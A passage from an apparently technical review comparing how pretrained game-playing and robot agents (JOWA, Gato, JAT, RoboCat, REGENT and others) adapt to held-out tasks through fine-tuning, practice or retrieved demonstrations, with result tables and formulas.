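Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues repeated this test with the same five games and share of the data. Their control was better because it used Scaled Q-learning's own network and loss. On the DQN scale, the pretrained agent scored on average 45% higher than the agent trained from scratch and 82% higher than agents pretrained with other methods. These gains are relative, so 45% could mean a rise from 40% to 58% of DQN's level.

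If the paper averages both figures in the same way, Scaled Q-learning trained from scratch scored about 25% higher than the other methods did with pretraining. Pretraining would then explain only part of Scaled Q-learning's lead, and its network and learning method would explain the rest.

One of the other methods, a masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden parts of a screen. Its encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning, while Scaled Q-learning's could be updated. The masked autoencoder's poor results may therefore be partly due to the freezing, not only to its pretraining.

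A separate experiment tested online fine-tuning on new variants of three training games:

- In the Breakout variant, the bricks are invisible unless the ball has recently hit one.
- The Freeway variant has buses and more traffic, and the vehicles move faster.
- The Hero variant starts at level 5.

After 3 million frames of play, the pretrained agent scored much higher than the same network trained from scratch. It also outperformed a DQN agent that had trained on the variant for 50 million frames. Each result is the average of two runs, and the researchers chose the better of two learning rates for every method and game.

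These variants have new levels, modes or visual conditions, but the agent had already learned the original games from recordings. Scaled Q-learning made online learning faster in the variants, but it failed to do so in Space Invaders, the only entirely new game tested online here.

### JOWA and MHWA with 5,000 expert steps

Cheng and colleagues' test has the clearest control of the four. They trained the 150-million-parameter JOWA from scratch on the same 5,000 steps, with 500,000 updates, ten times as many as the pretrained version received. It reached an interquartile mean of 18.1% of DQN's level, compared with 64.7% for the pretrained agent. Even when fine-tuned on beginners' play, the pretrained agent scored more than twice as high as the agent trained from scratch on expert play.

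*MHWA* repeats the protocol with the same games and number of expert steps. The original source of the DQN recordings is no longer public, so the study used a later release of the same data. It made 1,562 updates with batches of 1,024, which processes about as many samples as JOWA's 50,000 smaller batches. MHWA reached 64.3%, averaged over three runs. These are the raw scores:

| Game | Random | DQN | JOWA from scratch | JOWA pretrained | MHWA, three runs |
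|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 173 | 473 | 83 | 273 | 375 / 272 / 284 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 3,086 | 787 | 2,017 | 1,438 / 2,006 / 1,971 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 17.0 / 18.1 / 18.1 |
| Robotank | 2.2 | 63.9 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 12.4 / 11.3 / 9.3 |
| Yars' Revenge | 3,093 | 18,090 | 6,507 | 17,506 | 16,056 / 17,760 / 19,281 |

Pretrained JOWA reaches 96% of DQN's level in Pong and Yars' Revenge, 62% in Ms. Pac-Man, 37% in Robotank and 33% in Gravitar. Pretraining adds 73 points in Yars' Revenge but only 22 in Pong, where the agent trained from scratch already reaches 73%. DQN's own score can be low. In Ms. Pac-Man, it is less than half the human score of 6,952 listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

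MHWA does about as well as JOWA in Pong and Yars' Revenge, a little worse in Ms. Pac-Man and somewhat better in Gravitar. In Robotank, it averages 11.0 points, the same as JOWA trained from scratch. This suggests pretraining helped MHWA little or not at all in this game, but there is no from-scratch MHWA control to confirm it.

The three MHWA runs have similar interquartile means (64.8%, 63.5% and 64.5%), but their scores can vary widely in individual games. In Gravitar, they range from 33% to 67% of DQN's level. Cheng and colleagues give only one score per game for JOWA, so small differences between the two agents in a single game are weak evidence. A further MHWA run with JOWA's batch size of 32 reached 66.8%, which is also not enough to show that either agent transfers better.

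Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned several other pretrained agents on the same 5,000 steps:

| Pretrained agent | Interquartile mean, DQN scale |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20.5% |
| Scaled Q-learning | 35.5% |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 37.7% |
| Elastic DT | 38.0% |
| FICC | 57.5% |
| JOWA, 40 million parameters | 49.8% |
| JOWA, 70 million parameters | 60.3% |
| JOWA, 150 million parameters | 64.7% |

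The cloning agent scored barely higher than JOWA trained from scratch, so pretraining on many games didn't by itself produce good transfer. FICC, which came closest to the largest JOWA, also has a world model. Perhaps knowledge of how games respond to actions transfers better than knowledge of which actions players chose. But JOWA also uses its world model to plan during play, and planning accounted for most of its lead on the training games. Cheng and colleagues don't report the held-out scores without planning, so it's hard to tell how much of JOWA's advantage on new games comes from better transfer and how much from better planning.

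In the second stage of fine-tuning, JOWA also used its world model to generate the last two steps of each six-step training segment, although training on generated play had hurt the agent in pretraining. There is no test of whether this helped on the new games.

### Reading the results side by side

| Agent | Held-out games | Data from the new game | Updates | Score and scale | From-scratch control |
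|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders, Star Gunner | About 500,000 recorded steps, mixed quality | 100,000, batch 256 | Best of five pretraining methods; charts only | Conservative Q-learning, which scored lower |
| Scaled Q-learning, offline | The same five | 1% of the recordings, mixed quality | 300,000, batch 32 | 82% above other pretraining methods, DQN scale | Same network; pretrained agent 45% higher |
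| Scaled Q-learning, online | New variants of Breakout, Freeway and Hero | 3 million frames of its own play | Learns while playing | Above DQN trained for 50 million frames, game scores | Same network, which scored much lower |
| JOWA, 150 million parameters | Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank, Yars' Revenge | 5,000 expert steps | 50,000, batch 32 | 64.7%, DQN scale | Same network with 500,000 updates: 18.1% |
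| MHWA, 77 million parameters | The same five as JOWA | 5,000 expert steps | 1,562, batch 1,024 | 64.3%, DQN scale | None |

JOWA and MHWA can be compared because they share games, data size and scale, but the other rows can't be ranked against them. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer and JOWA have only two held-out games in common, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer also had about 100 times as much data from each new game, though much of it was poor play, and it was pretrained on 41 games, compared with 15 for JOWA.

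These differences can change which agent scores higher. In the paper that introduced it, Scaled Q-learning transferred much better than the Decision Transformer, with 1% of the recordings and 300,000 updates. In Cheng and colleagues' test, with 5,000 expert steps and 50,000 updates, it scored slightly lower. Expert data favours methods that imitate, and a small sample particularly hurts an agent that has to learn new output layers. Cheng and colleagues also used their own version of Scaled Q-learning, pretrained more briefly, which alone could explain the reversal.

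In the offline tests, fine-tuning also produces a separate set of weights for each new game. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their generalist separately on each of five held-out games, including Pong and Alien, which produced five specialist models of 200 million parameters each. None of the four teams reports how well a fine-tuned model still plays the games it was pretrained on, or trains one model on all the new games together.

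## What decides whether fine-tuning works on a new task

Pretraining doesn't always help as much as it did in those Atari tests. Gato gained nothing from it in Boxing, and fine-tuning JAT on new tasks mostly failed. But some robots have learned new tasks from a few hundred demonstrations, or even one.

### Gato's four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of Gato's pretraining: swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly task for Meta-World's robot arm, collecting apples in the right order in a 3D world from DeepMind Lab, and Boxing on Atari. To see which pretraining data mattered, they compared four versions of a 364-million-parameter model. One was pretrained on all the data, one only on other tasks from the same domain, and one only on text and captioned images. The fourth started from random weights.

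They fine-tuned each version on 1 to 1,000 episodes of the new task, drawn from the 2,000 best episodes of the agent that supplied the recordings. Each run had 10,000 updates. Reed and colleagues show the scores only in charts, but describe how the versions compared:

| New task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Best | Second | No better than random weights |
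| Assembly | Best, by a smaller margin | Second | Worse than random weights |
| Apples | No better than same domain | Close to the maximum score | Better than random weights |
| Boxing | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights |

The pole and assembly tasks give the agent numbers instead of images, so it isn't surprising that pretraining on captioned images didn't help there. It did help on the apple task, perhaps because DeepMind Lab's worlds look more natural. Adding data from other domains to same-domain pretraining improved results in only two of the four tasks.

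Boxing is the clearest case of negative transfer, where pretraining makes an agent worse on a new task. Even the version pretrained on other Atari games did worse than one that started from random weights. The learning rate of 0.00001 should have favoured the pretrained versions, because it is low for a network learning from scratch. Still, this is one game, and Scaled Q-learning and JOWA both gained from pretraining on other Atari games.

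### Stacking blue on green

Gato did much better with a new stacking task on a real robot. Its pretraining recordings always show the robot putting the red block on the blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. The blocks had shapes that were not in the pretraining data. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts, while a behaviour cloning agent trained from scratch succeeded in 1 of 200. The behaviour cloning agent usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

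Pretraining may not explain the whole gap between Gato and the agent trained from scratch. Reed and colleagues also added simulated demonstrations of the new task to Gato's fine-tuning data, which improved its performance. They don't say whether the other agent was trained on them too.

The stacking task is also much closer to Gato's training than Boxing is. That training already covered this arm, its cameras and controls, and gripping and stacking blocks, so Gato mainly had to learn which block goes where. Boxing shared only the screen format and the joystick with Gato's earlier tasks.

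When only the shapes of the blocks were new, Gato matched the agent that supplied the demonstrations after fine-tuning on ten episodes. It did better than that agent with 100 to 1,000 episodes, though its performance fell slightly with 5,000. In simulation, larger models generally needed fewer episodes. However, in another simulated test, a model pretrained only on stacking adapted better overall than one pretrained on everything, so broad training seems to have made Gato less efficient at learning new stacking tasks at this size.

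### JAT on new tasks from familiar suites

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, tested JAT as a baseline for their agent. They retrained it without five Meta-World tasks, five Atari games and two simulated bodies, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the held-out tasks. The Meta-World tasks had 25 to 100 demonstrations each. The three Atari games in the main comparison had 3 to 16 episodes each, or about 12,000 to 28,000 steps.

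The experiments used two fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while IA3 freezes the network and trains only a small set of scaling factors. The table gives results for the version of JAT with the most pretraining data, fine-tuned on the largest number of demonstrations. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the expert is 100%.

| New task | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | IA3 | From scratch |
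|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Box closing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Door locking | 24% | 28% | 42% | 3% |
| Door unlocking | 6% | 8% | 24% | 3% |
| Hand insertion | 1% | 3% | 61% | 1% |
| Pong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alien | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

Across all these tasks and amounts of data, full fine-tuning raised the average only from 4.0% to 5.2%, while IA3 reached 14.3%. The demonstrations contained enough information to do much better, since a program that copied the action taken at the most similar recorded observation averaged 47.3%.

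JAT's fine-tuning procedure probably contributed to these failures. For full fine-tuning, Sridhar and colleagues made only three passes over the demonstrations, at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate, to avoid overwriting what the network had learned. The successful Atari teams used each recorded step about 20 to 320 times. The same procedure added only 3 points to the score of REGENT, Sridhar and colleagues' own agent. IA3 reached 61% in hand insertion, so the pretrained network contained something useful for that task that full fine-tuning didn't bring out.

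The from-scratch control used a different, smaller network and was also trained for only three passes over the data, so its near-zero scores don't show how much a fresh network could learn from these demonstrations. The experiment is good evidence that this way of fine-tuning JAT fails, but weaker evidence that JAT's pretraining is of little use.

### RoboCat's new manipulation tasks

The year after Gato, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, kept most of its architecture but concentrated the training data on robot arms. RoboCat learned 240 manipulation tasks, in simulation and on real robots. It receives an image of the finished task as its goal. The researchers then fine-tuned it separately on each of 13 new tasks. The table gives average success rates for each type of task on real robots:

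| New type of task | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Putting fruit in a bowl | 84% | 84% |
| Taking fruit out of a bowl | 64% | 72% |
| Taking shapes out of a base | 70% | 82% |
| Fitting shapes into matching holes | 6% | 13% |
| Lifting a gear with a new arm and hand | 56% | 86% |

For comparison, Bousmalis and colleagues tried 59 networks pretrained on images and fine-tuned the best two on the same demonstrations. Both performed very poorly, so recognising objects well was not enough for fine-tuning to work.

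More varied robot data also helped. The full RoboCat learned the insertion and removal tasks better than a version trained only on a subset of the structure-building tasks. With 500 demonstrations, that narrower version succeeded at blue-on-green stacking 88% of the time, compared with 60% for Gato. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Gato also had simulated demonstrations of this task for fine-tuning but hadn't seen the objects in pretraining.

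Bousmalis and colleagues also used fine-tuned specialists to build a better generalist. They fine-tuned versions of the model on several new tasks, used these to collect more data on real robots, and trained a new generalist on the original and new data together. It performed about as well as the specialists on most of the added tasks, and sometimes better. This avoids having to choose between old and new skills, but requires training the large model again.

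### One demonstration followed by practice

In August 2026, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, reduced the data to a single demonstration and let the robot practise. They started with π0.5, a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their method, MIDAS, has two stages:

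1. The model learns from the demonstration by behaviour cloning.
2. The researchers freeze the model and train a small network to correct its movements. A second small network, the critic, estimates how good each movement is from the results of the robot's attempts.

If the frozen model and the small network propose a movement $a$ in situation $s$, the training program moves it in the direction that the critic $Q$ estimates is better:

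$$a^\star = a + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The small network then learns to output $a^\star$. Successful attempts are rare at first, so the program shows them to the critic more often than they occur.

| Test | Before adaptation | After one demonstration | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, ten simulated tasks | 0% | 33.5% | 91.2% |
| RoboCasa, three simulated tasks | 0% | 22.2% | 89.3% |
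| Real robot, two tasks | – | 33.5% | 73.5% |

Each real-robot task had only 15 test attempts. Five to six hours of practice on the harder task, placing a knife and a doughnut on a plate, raised success from 27% to 80%.

Both stages were necessary. Without the demonstration, the robot never succeeded during practice, so it had no successes to learn from. When it continued to clone its own successful attempts without a critic, it reached only 39.0% on LIBERO-Long. Kowshik and colleagues examined one critical moment in a task and found that the corrected movement was far from anything the cloned model normally produced. Copying the model's successes more closely would therefore not have been enough there.

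After practice, the agent averaged 88.7% success on five tasks, but its success rate fell to 0% when the researchers swapped the starting positions of two objects. Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice made the agent much more robust to moved objects, though it still struggled with changes that required a new way of grasping.

### Unfamiliar screens and controls

Reed and colleagues suspect that Gato didn't benefit from pretraining in Boxing because the game looks so different from the rest of its data. They also cite *Progressive Neural Networks*, which attributes the difficulty of transfer in Atari to how much the games differ in visuals, controls and strategy. These three usually change together, so experiments on transfer between whole games can't show which matters most.

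In Kowshik and colleagues' robot experiments, changing the colours and textures of objects affected success much less than swapping their positions. Practice failed when the correcting network had to learn visual features from scratch. It worked with features from a general image model, but took longer than with features from π0.5, which had been trained to control robots. Features trained for acting therefore seem to transfer better than features trained only for recognising images.

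New controls also make adaptation harder, though fine-tuning can sometimes overcome this. RoboCat was tested on lifting a gear with a new arm and hand that needed 14 numbers per action, whereas its training robots used at most seven. It never succeeded without fine-tuning, but succeeded 86% of the time after fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations. Much of the task was familiar, because RoboCat had already lifted the same kind of gear with another arm. JAT did far worse with its two new simulated bodies. After full fine-tuning, even the version with the most pretraining data averaged 2.1% of the expert level, compared with 3.1% for a network trained from scratch.

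The same button can have different effects in different Atari games. The button that serves the ball in Breakout throws a punch in Boxing, so an agent may have to unlearn what a button did in earlier games. Remapping the buttons in a familiar game would isolate this effect, but none of these studies does so.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

More demonstrations often help, but a shortage of them doesn't explain every failure. RoboCat put fruit in a bowl equally well whether it was fine-tuned on 500 or 1,000 demonstrations. Fitting shapes into holes remained difficult even with 1,000, perhaps because that task often requires turning the object precisely. JAT failed even with demonstrations that were enough for a simple copying program to play reasonably well.

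The source of the data also matters. With 100 episodes of blue-on-green stacking, the narrower RoboCat reached 82% success when the episodes came from people controlling the robot and 63% when they came from another agent. With 500 episodes, the gap was smaller (88% versus 84%).

Demonstrations also rarely show how to recover from the agent's mistakes. After one demonstration, π0.5 often approached the right objects in the right order but failed to grasp them properly. Practice gave it experience with these failures, which another perfect demonstration might not have included.

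### Forgetting useful skills during practice

Fine-tuning can also destroy skills the agent will need later. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that can pick up objects but must learn to open a drawer before it can use that skill. Early in training, it only gets experience with the closed drawer. Updates that improve its drawer opening also change the weights it uses for picking up objects, and no new experience corrects the damage. By the time the robot can open the drawer, it has forgotten how to pick up objects.

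Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a simulated robot that had to complete four tasks in a row and had already learned the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as training from scratch. But when the researchers added a loss that preserved the old skills, the robot completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts.

They compared several ways of preserving skills, including these two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{kick}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

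Here $\pi_*$ is the pretrained policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the one being trained. Both losses penalise $\pi_\theta$ for differing from $\pi_*$. The replay loss applies this penalty in states $\mathcal{B}$ saved from pretraining, while the second loss, called kickstarting, applies it in the states the agent currently encounters.

The better choice depends on where the pretrained policy is good. In the drawer example, kickstarting would train the robot to keep handling the closed drawer as it did before, although it never learned to open one. The replay loss lets it learn this while protecting its ability to pick things up. The replay loss also helped an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge that had trained only on the seventh room and later ones. The advantage appeared after about 20 million steps, when the agent began to reach the seventh room.

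Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, a long dungeon game. The pretrained network had imitated a good player throughout the game but rarely got past the first level itself. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score from just over 5,000 points, while kickstarting raised it above 10,000.

In all three experiments, the pretrained skills came from the task the agent later practised. The experiments show how an agent can lose useful skills, but not whether skills from one Atari game help in another. Forgetting should be less of a problem when fine-tuning on recordings, because complete episodes include the later parts of the task from the start of fine-tuning. MIDAS limits the risk of forgetting during practice by freezing the large model.

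### Outdated values and networks that learn poorly

A pretrained Q-function estimates the return from continuing to act like the pretrained policy, so its estimates may no longer apply once fine-tuning changes the policy. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* attributes the poor results of pretrained Q-functions to this mismatch, which remained even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time.

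Fine-tuning worked better when the Q-function's training started with more varied data. The researchers trained several policies on the same demonstrations, then pretrained the Q-function on all the policies' attempts. Performance after fine-tuning was on average 26% higher than with ordinary Q-function pretraining.

These experiments used the same task for pretraining and fine-tuning. A new task can also have different rewards, so the old values are even more likely to be wrong. However, JOWA kept its value layers and still did well on new Atari games, so discarding pretrained values isn't always best. MIDAS reuses π0.5's useful visual features but trains a new critic, so it doesn't rely on old values.

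Long pretraining might also leave a network less able to learn anything new. This could explain why all three pretrained versions of Gato did worse in Boxing than a network that started from random weights, even the version that had never trained on a game. But pretraining helped the same versions on some of the other new tasks, so they had not lost the ability to learn in general. Their weights may simply have been a bad starting point for Boxing. Fine-tuning for longer and at a higher learning rate would help tell these explanations apart, but Reed and colleagues don't report such a test.

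### What to check before and during fine-tuning

The first thing to check is how well the pretrained agent performs on its own training tasks. The version of JAT that Sridhar and colleagues trained on less data averaged 28% of the expert level on its Meta-World training tasks and 13% on its Atari games, so it had few reliable skills to transfer. It also helps to compare the new task with the most similar training task, especially the controls and movements each requires.

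A small trial can show whether the agent succeeds often enough to improve with practice. In Kowshik and colleagues' simulated tests, success on one task rose from 4% after the demonstration to 83% after practice. On another task, loading a dishwasher, it stayed at 0% throughout. A success rate of a few percent may therefore be enough for practice to work, but an agent that never succeeds probably needs more demonstrations first.

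Prediction error on held-back recordings is a poor guide to progress. Reed and colleagues found that it didn't correlate well with Gato's scores on held-out tasks. Bousmalis and colleagues instead tested RoboCat for 25 episodes after every 5,000 updates, then ran the best version for another 100 episodes to measure its final performance.

If a network trained from scratch does as well as the pretrained agent, the agent may still have had useful skills and lost them. To find out, Wołczyk and colleagues started NetHack episodes at later levels, from positions an expert had reached, and tracked the agent's scores there during fine-tuning. The following signs suggest that pretraining isn't helping, or that fine-tuning is wasting it:

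| Sign | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay flat with more demonstrations, but copying the nearest recorded action works | Fine-tuning is too brief or too gentle | More passes, a higher learning rate, or training only a few weights |
| Scores in later parts of the task fall early in practice | Forgetting | A loss that preserves old skills, or freezing the main network |
| Practice never produces a success | The agent starts too far from a solution | More demonstrations, or an easier starting position |
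| A network trained from scratch learns faster or scores higher | Negative transfer | Pretraining on closer tasks, resetting some layers, or starting from scratch |

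## Adapting from demonstrations without changing the weights

Reed and colleagues hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, without fine-tuning. But in their early tests on new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with a demonstration than without one. Changing the structure of the prompt made little difference. They attributed this to Gato's short context window and used fine-tuning instead.

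### How much of a demonstration Gato can read

Block stacking on the real robot illustrates the problem. An episode lasts 400 steps, or 20 seconds, and each step includes two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels. Gato cuts each image into 8 × 8 = 64 patches, so the images alone take 128 tokens per step. The appendix to Gato's paper gives the length of an episode as

$$L = T(k + m + n + 1 + A)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. Each step has $k$ text tokens, $m$ image patches, $n$ other readings, one separator and $A$ action tokens. Here $k = 0$, $m = 128$ and $A = 5$ (four velocities and a gripper command). The value of $n$ follows from the size of the dataset. The real-robot recordings contain about 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes, which is 62,400 per episode or 156 per step. That leaves 22 tokens for the joint angles and the positions of the arm and gripper. The simulated recordings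 of the same task give almost the same figure, 158 tokens per step.

A window of 1,024 tokens therefore holds six complete steps, or about a third of a second, and the whole demonstration would fill 61 windows. Each new step pushes part of the prompt out of the window, although Reed and colleagues reduced this problem by letting Gato reuse some internal results from earlier windows. To let the model make 20 decisions per second on the physical robot, they cut the context to a single step, which left no room for a demonstration.

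The argument is weaker for tasks with small images and short episodes. By the same arithmetic, an average Procgen episode takes about 2,800 tokens, so more than a third of it would fit in the context window. Reed and colleagues don't say which new environments they tried, so it is unclear whether any had episodes this short.

Gato's training also did little to encourage learning from demonstrations. Its prompts all came from tasks in its training data, so it only needed them to identify the task. A longer context window would not have changed this.

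An experiment by Sridhar and colleagues supports this second explanation. At every step, they replaced JAT's recent history with the most similar moments from demonstrations of the new task, so the length of the demonstrations no longer mattered. JAT's average score on eight held-out Meta-World and Atari tasks rose from 1.9% to 16.5% of the expert level, but its score in each Atari game never exceeded 2%. REGENT, which they trained to use this kind of context, averaged 60.2%. Relevant demonstrations in the context window therefore help, but much less if the model hasn't learned to use them.

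### Training on several episodes of the same level

Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, built their training data so that using demonstrations would help. Their multi-trajectory transformer reads several whole episodes of the same task in a row and learns to predict the expert's actions in all of them. Its context window has 2,048 entries, only twice as many as Gato's, but it holds roughly 1,000 steps because each screen takes one entry instead of dozens.

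The first experiment tested whether the format of the training data matters by itself. Two transformers trained on 100,000 levels of a six-room dungeon from MiniHack, a collection of small tasks based on NetHack. One trained on single episodes and the other on sequences of several episodes. Both then received, in their input, the same single demonstration of a new task, a labyrinth in which reaching the goal earns 1 point. The transformer trained on several episodes averaged 0.78 points and the other averaged −0.32, a difference that must come from training.

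Raparthy and colleagues then varied the training data and the model to see what else helps:

- **Repeated levels.** They define trajectory burstiness as the probability that a training sequence contains at least two episodes of the same level. The higher it was, the more the model gained from a demonstration. An episode from another level gives less information about what to do in this one, so a model trained on such sequences has less reason to look at it.
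- **Some randomness.** In a deterministic game, two expert episodes of the same level can be identical, and the model can predict one by copying the other. Sticky actions make the episodes diverge, so the model has to match situations that are similar but not identical. Models trained with sticky actions did better on the new task whether or not the new task had them.
- **More levels, tasks and parameters.** Performance on new tasks improved up to about 30,000 levels, eight tasks and 30 million parameters, and then levelled off.

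In the harder test, Raparthy and colleagues trained the model on 12 Procgen games and tested it on four others: Climber, Jumper, Ninja and Plunder. Its scores rose as they gave it more demonstrations, and it outperformed transformers trained on single episodes.

However, the demonstrations always came from the level the agent was about to play, so although the game was new, the agent had already seen a route through that level. Its main remaining difficulty was recovering when a sticky action, which occurred with 20% probability, knocked it off the route. In Plunder, the transformer did only about as well as a lookup table that repeats the expert's action whenever it finds an identical screen. This kind of adaptation is useful if someone can demonstrate the exact situation in advance, but it is much easier than watching one level of Ninja and then playing another.

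### REGENT: copying the nearest example and correcting it

REGENT builds on Retrieve and Play, which is what Sridhar and colleagues call the simple copying program that outscored the fine-tuned versions of JAT. For Atari, an image network trained on ordinary photographs turns the last four frames into a list of 512 numbers, and the program measures the distance between these lists. The program needs no training on any game, and unlike the lookup table, it can act on a screen that differs slightly from every recorded one.

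REGENT gives a transformer the 19 nearest observations from the demonstrations, nearest first, each with its action and previous reward, followed by the current observation. The input has 40 entries, for 20 observations and 20 actions, however long the demonstrations are. In the largest Pong test, the search covers 26,400 recorded steps. The demonstrations therefore don't have to fit in the context window, as they do with Gato, but the input includes nothing from earlier in the current game except the last four frames and the previous reward.

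Sridhar and colleagues trained REGENT on 14.5 million steps from 145 tasks in Atari, Meta-World, BabyAI and MuJoCo. They never retrieved a training example's neighbours from the episode being predicted, since those neighbours would have made the right action too easy to find. They also stopped after one pass through the data because longer training made the model worse at learning from its context. Gato's dozens of passes through its Atari recordings may also have reduced its use of prompts.

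The final policy mixes the copied action with the transformer's prediction:

$$\pi(a \mid s, c) = e^{-\lambda d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid s, c) + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda d}\right)\pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$$

Here $s$ is the current observation and previous reward, $c$ is the set of retrieved neighbours, $d$ is the distance to the nearest one, and $\lambda = 10$. Distances are scaled so that the 95th percentile of distances in that task's demonstrations equals 1, and larger distances are capped at 1. At a distance of 0.05, the copied action gets a weight of $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. At 0.3, its weight falls to 0.05, and the output comes almost entirely from the transformer.

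When the current screen is close to a demonstration, the transformer can rarely outweigh the copied action. Suppose REGENT is playing Pong and the paddle moves up in the nearest recorded screen, at a distance of 0.05, but the transformer gives moving down a probability of 90%. In games with discrete actions, $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ also spreads a little probability over the other moves, and more at larger distances. At this distance, with 18 moves, it gives the copied move 95%, and REGENT gives $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ a weight of 0.61. REGENT then moves up with a probability of at least 0.61 × 0.95 = 58% and down with a probability of about 36%.

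### Results on held-out tasks

The next table shows scores, again as percentages of the expert level, with the most demonstrations tested (100 per Meta-World task and 6 to 16 episodes per Atari game). The last column gives JAT's scores with the same retrieved examples and no further training.

| Held-out task | Copying the nearest action | REGENT | JAT with retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 33% | 67% | 6% |
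| Box closing | 81% | 93% | 56% |
| Door locking | 64% | 85% | 48% |
| Door unlocking | 86% | 90% | 45% |
| Hand insertion | 69% | 82% | 23% |
| Pong | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| Alien | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 82% | 86% | 1% |

REGENT scores far higher than the fine-tuned versions of JAT in Ms. Pac-Man and the Meta-World tasks, even though its weights are frozen. Only its lead over the copying program can be a benefit of pretraining, because that program never trained on any other task. REGENT scores twice as high as the program in bin picking, but leads by only 4 to 7 points in the three Atari games. Most of its score in Ms. Pac-Man therefore comes from good demonstrations of that game rather than from pretraining on 52 other Atari games.

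Procgen gives a clearer sign of learning. Sridhar and colleagues trained a smaller version of REGENT on 12 of the games and tested it on the same four new games as Raparthy and colleagues. These are the raw scores with four demonstrations:

| New game | Multi-trajectory transformer | Copying the nearest action | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Jumper | 4.7 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
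| Ninja | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Plunder | 2.5 | 8.3 | 12.3 |

Copying alone outscores the multi-trajectory transformer in three of the four games. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because Raparthy and colleagues had to stop its games after 200 steps to limit the computation needed to process so many episodes. Even so, if approximate matching does this well, the transformer's lead over the exact-match lookup table is weak evidence that it adapts.

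REGENT scores between 35% and 52% higher than copying in these games, with a median of 43%. The median gain is also 43% on new levels of its 12 training games, so the transformer's training seems to help as much in a new game as in a familiar one. With 20 demonstrations, the median gain in the new games falls to 15%. Copying works better when the nearest recorded screen is closer to the current one, which leaves less for the transformer to correct.

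### Long games, new bodies and the transformer on its own

The Atari results cover only three of the five held-out games. Space Invaders and Star Gunner last about ten times as long as Pong, and Sridhar and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because every method struggled with them. In a longer game, a few demonstration episodes cover less of what can happen, and the agent has more chances to drift into situations that no demonstration covers.

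REGENT failed in a different way on robots with new bodies. Sridhar and colleagues held out two simulated MuJoCo robots, a running half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. With 100 demonstrations of each, copying the nearest action reached 10% of the expert level on the half-cheetah and 25% on the hopper, while REGENT reached 0% and 1%. The transformer's corrections lowered the scores, probably because they suited the bodies it had trained on. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations raised REGENT to 34% on the half-cheetah, which beat copying, and 12% on the hopper, which did not.

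REGENT also depends heavily on the mixing formula. Sridhar and colleagues report in one sentence, without figures, that REGENT plays unseen tasks like a random agent when they remove the mixing. This is less surprising if they removed it only after training, because the transformer had learned to correct a copied action, not to choose one by itself. If they also trained the model without it, the result would mean that the transformer couldn't turn 19 relevant examples into a sensible action, even with the best one at the front of its input.

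Other tests show that the transformer makes some use of the examples. REGENT generally did better with more neighbours, though the gains soon levelled off. In the unseen Atari games, it did much worse when the researchers shuffled the neighbours or reversed their order. This suggests that it learned to rely especially on the first example, which would mean that it partly copies too.

### A bound that is almost never useful

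Sridhar and colleagues also prove a limit on how far REGENT's return can fall below the expert's. For an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, it is

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{REGENT}) \le \min\left\{H,\; H^2\left(1 - e^{-\lambda d_{\max}}\right)\right\}$$

where $J$ is the average return. To find $d_{\max}$, take every situation that could arise in the task, measure its distance to the nearest demonstrated one, and keep the largest of these distances.

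No agent can lose more than $H$ points in $H$ steps, so the bound is informative only when the second term is smaller than $H$. For 100 steps, this requires

$$1 - e^{-10\, d_{\max}} < \frac{1}{100}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{\max} < \frac{-\ln 0.99}{10} \approx 0.001$$

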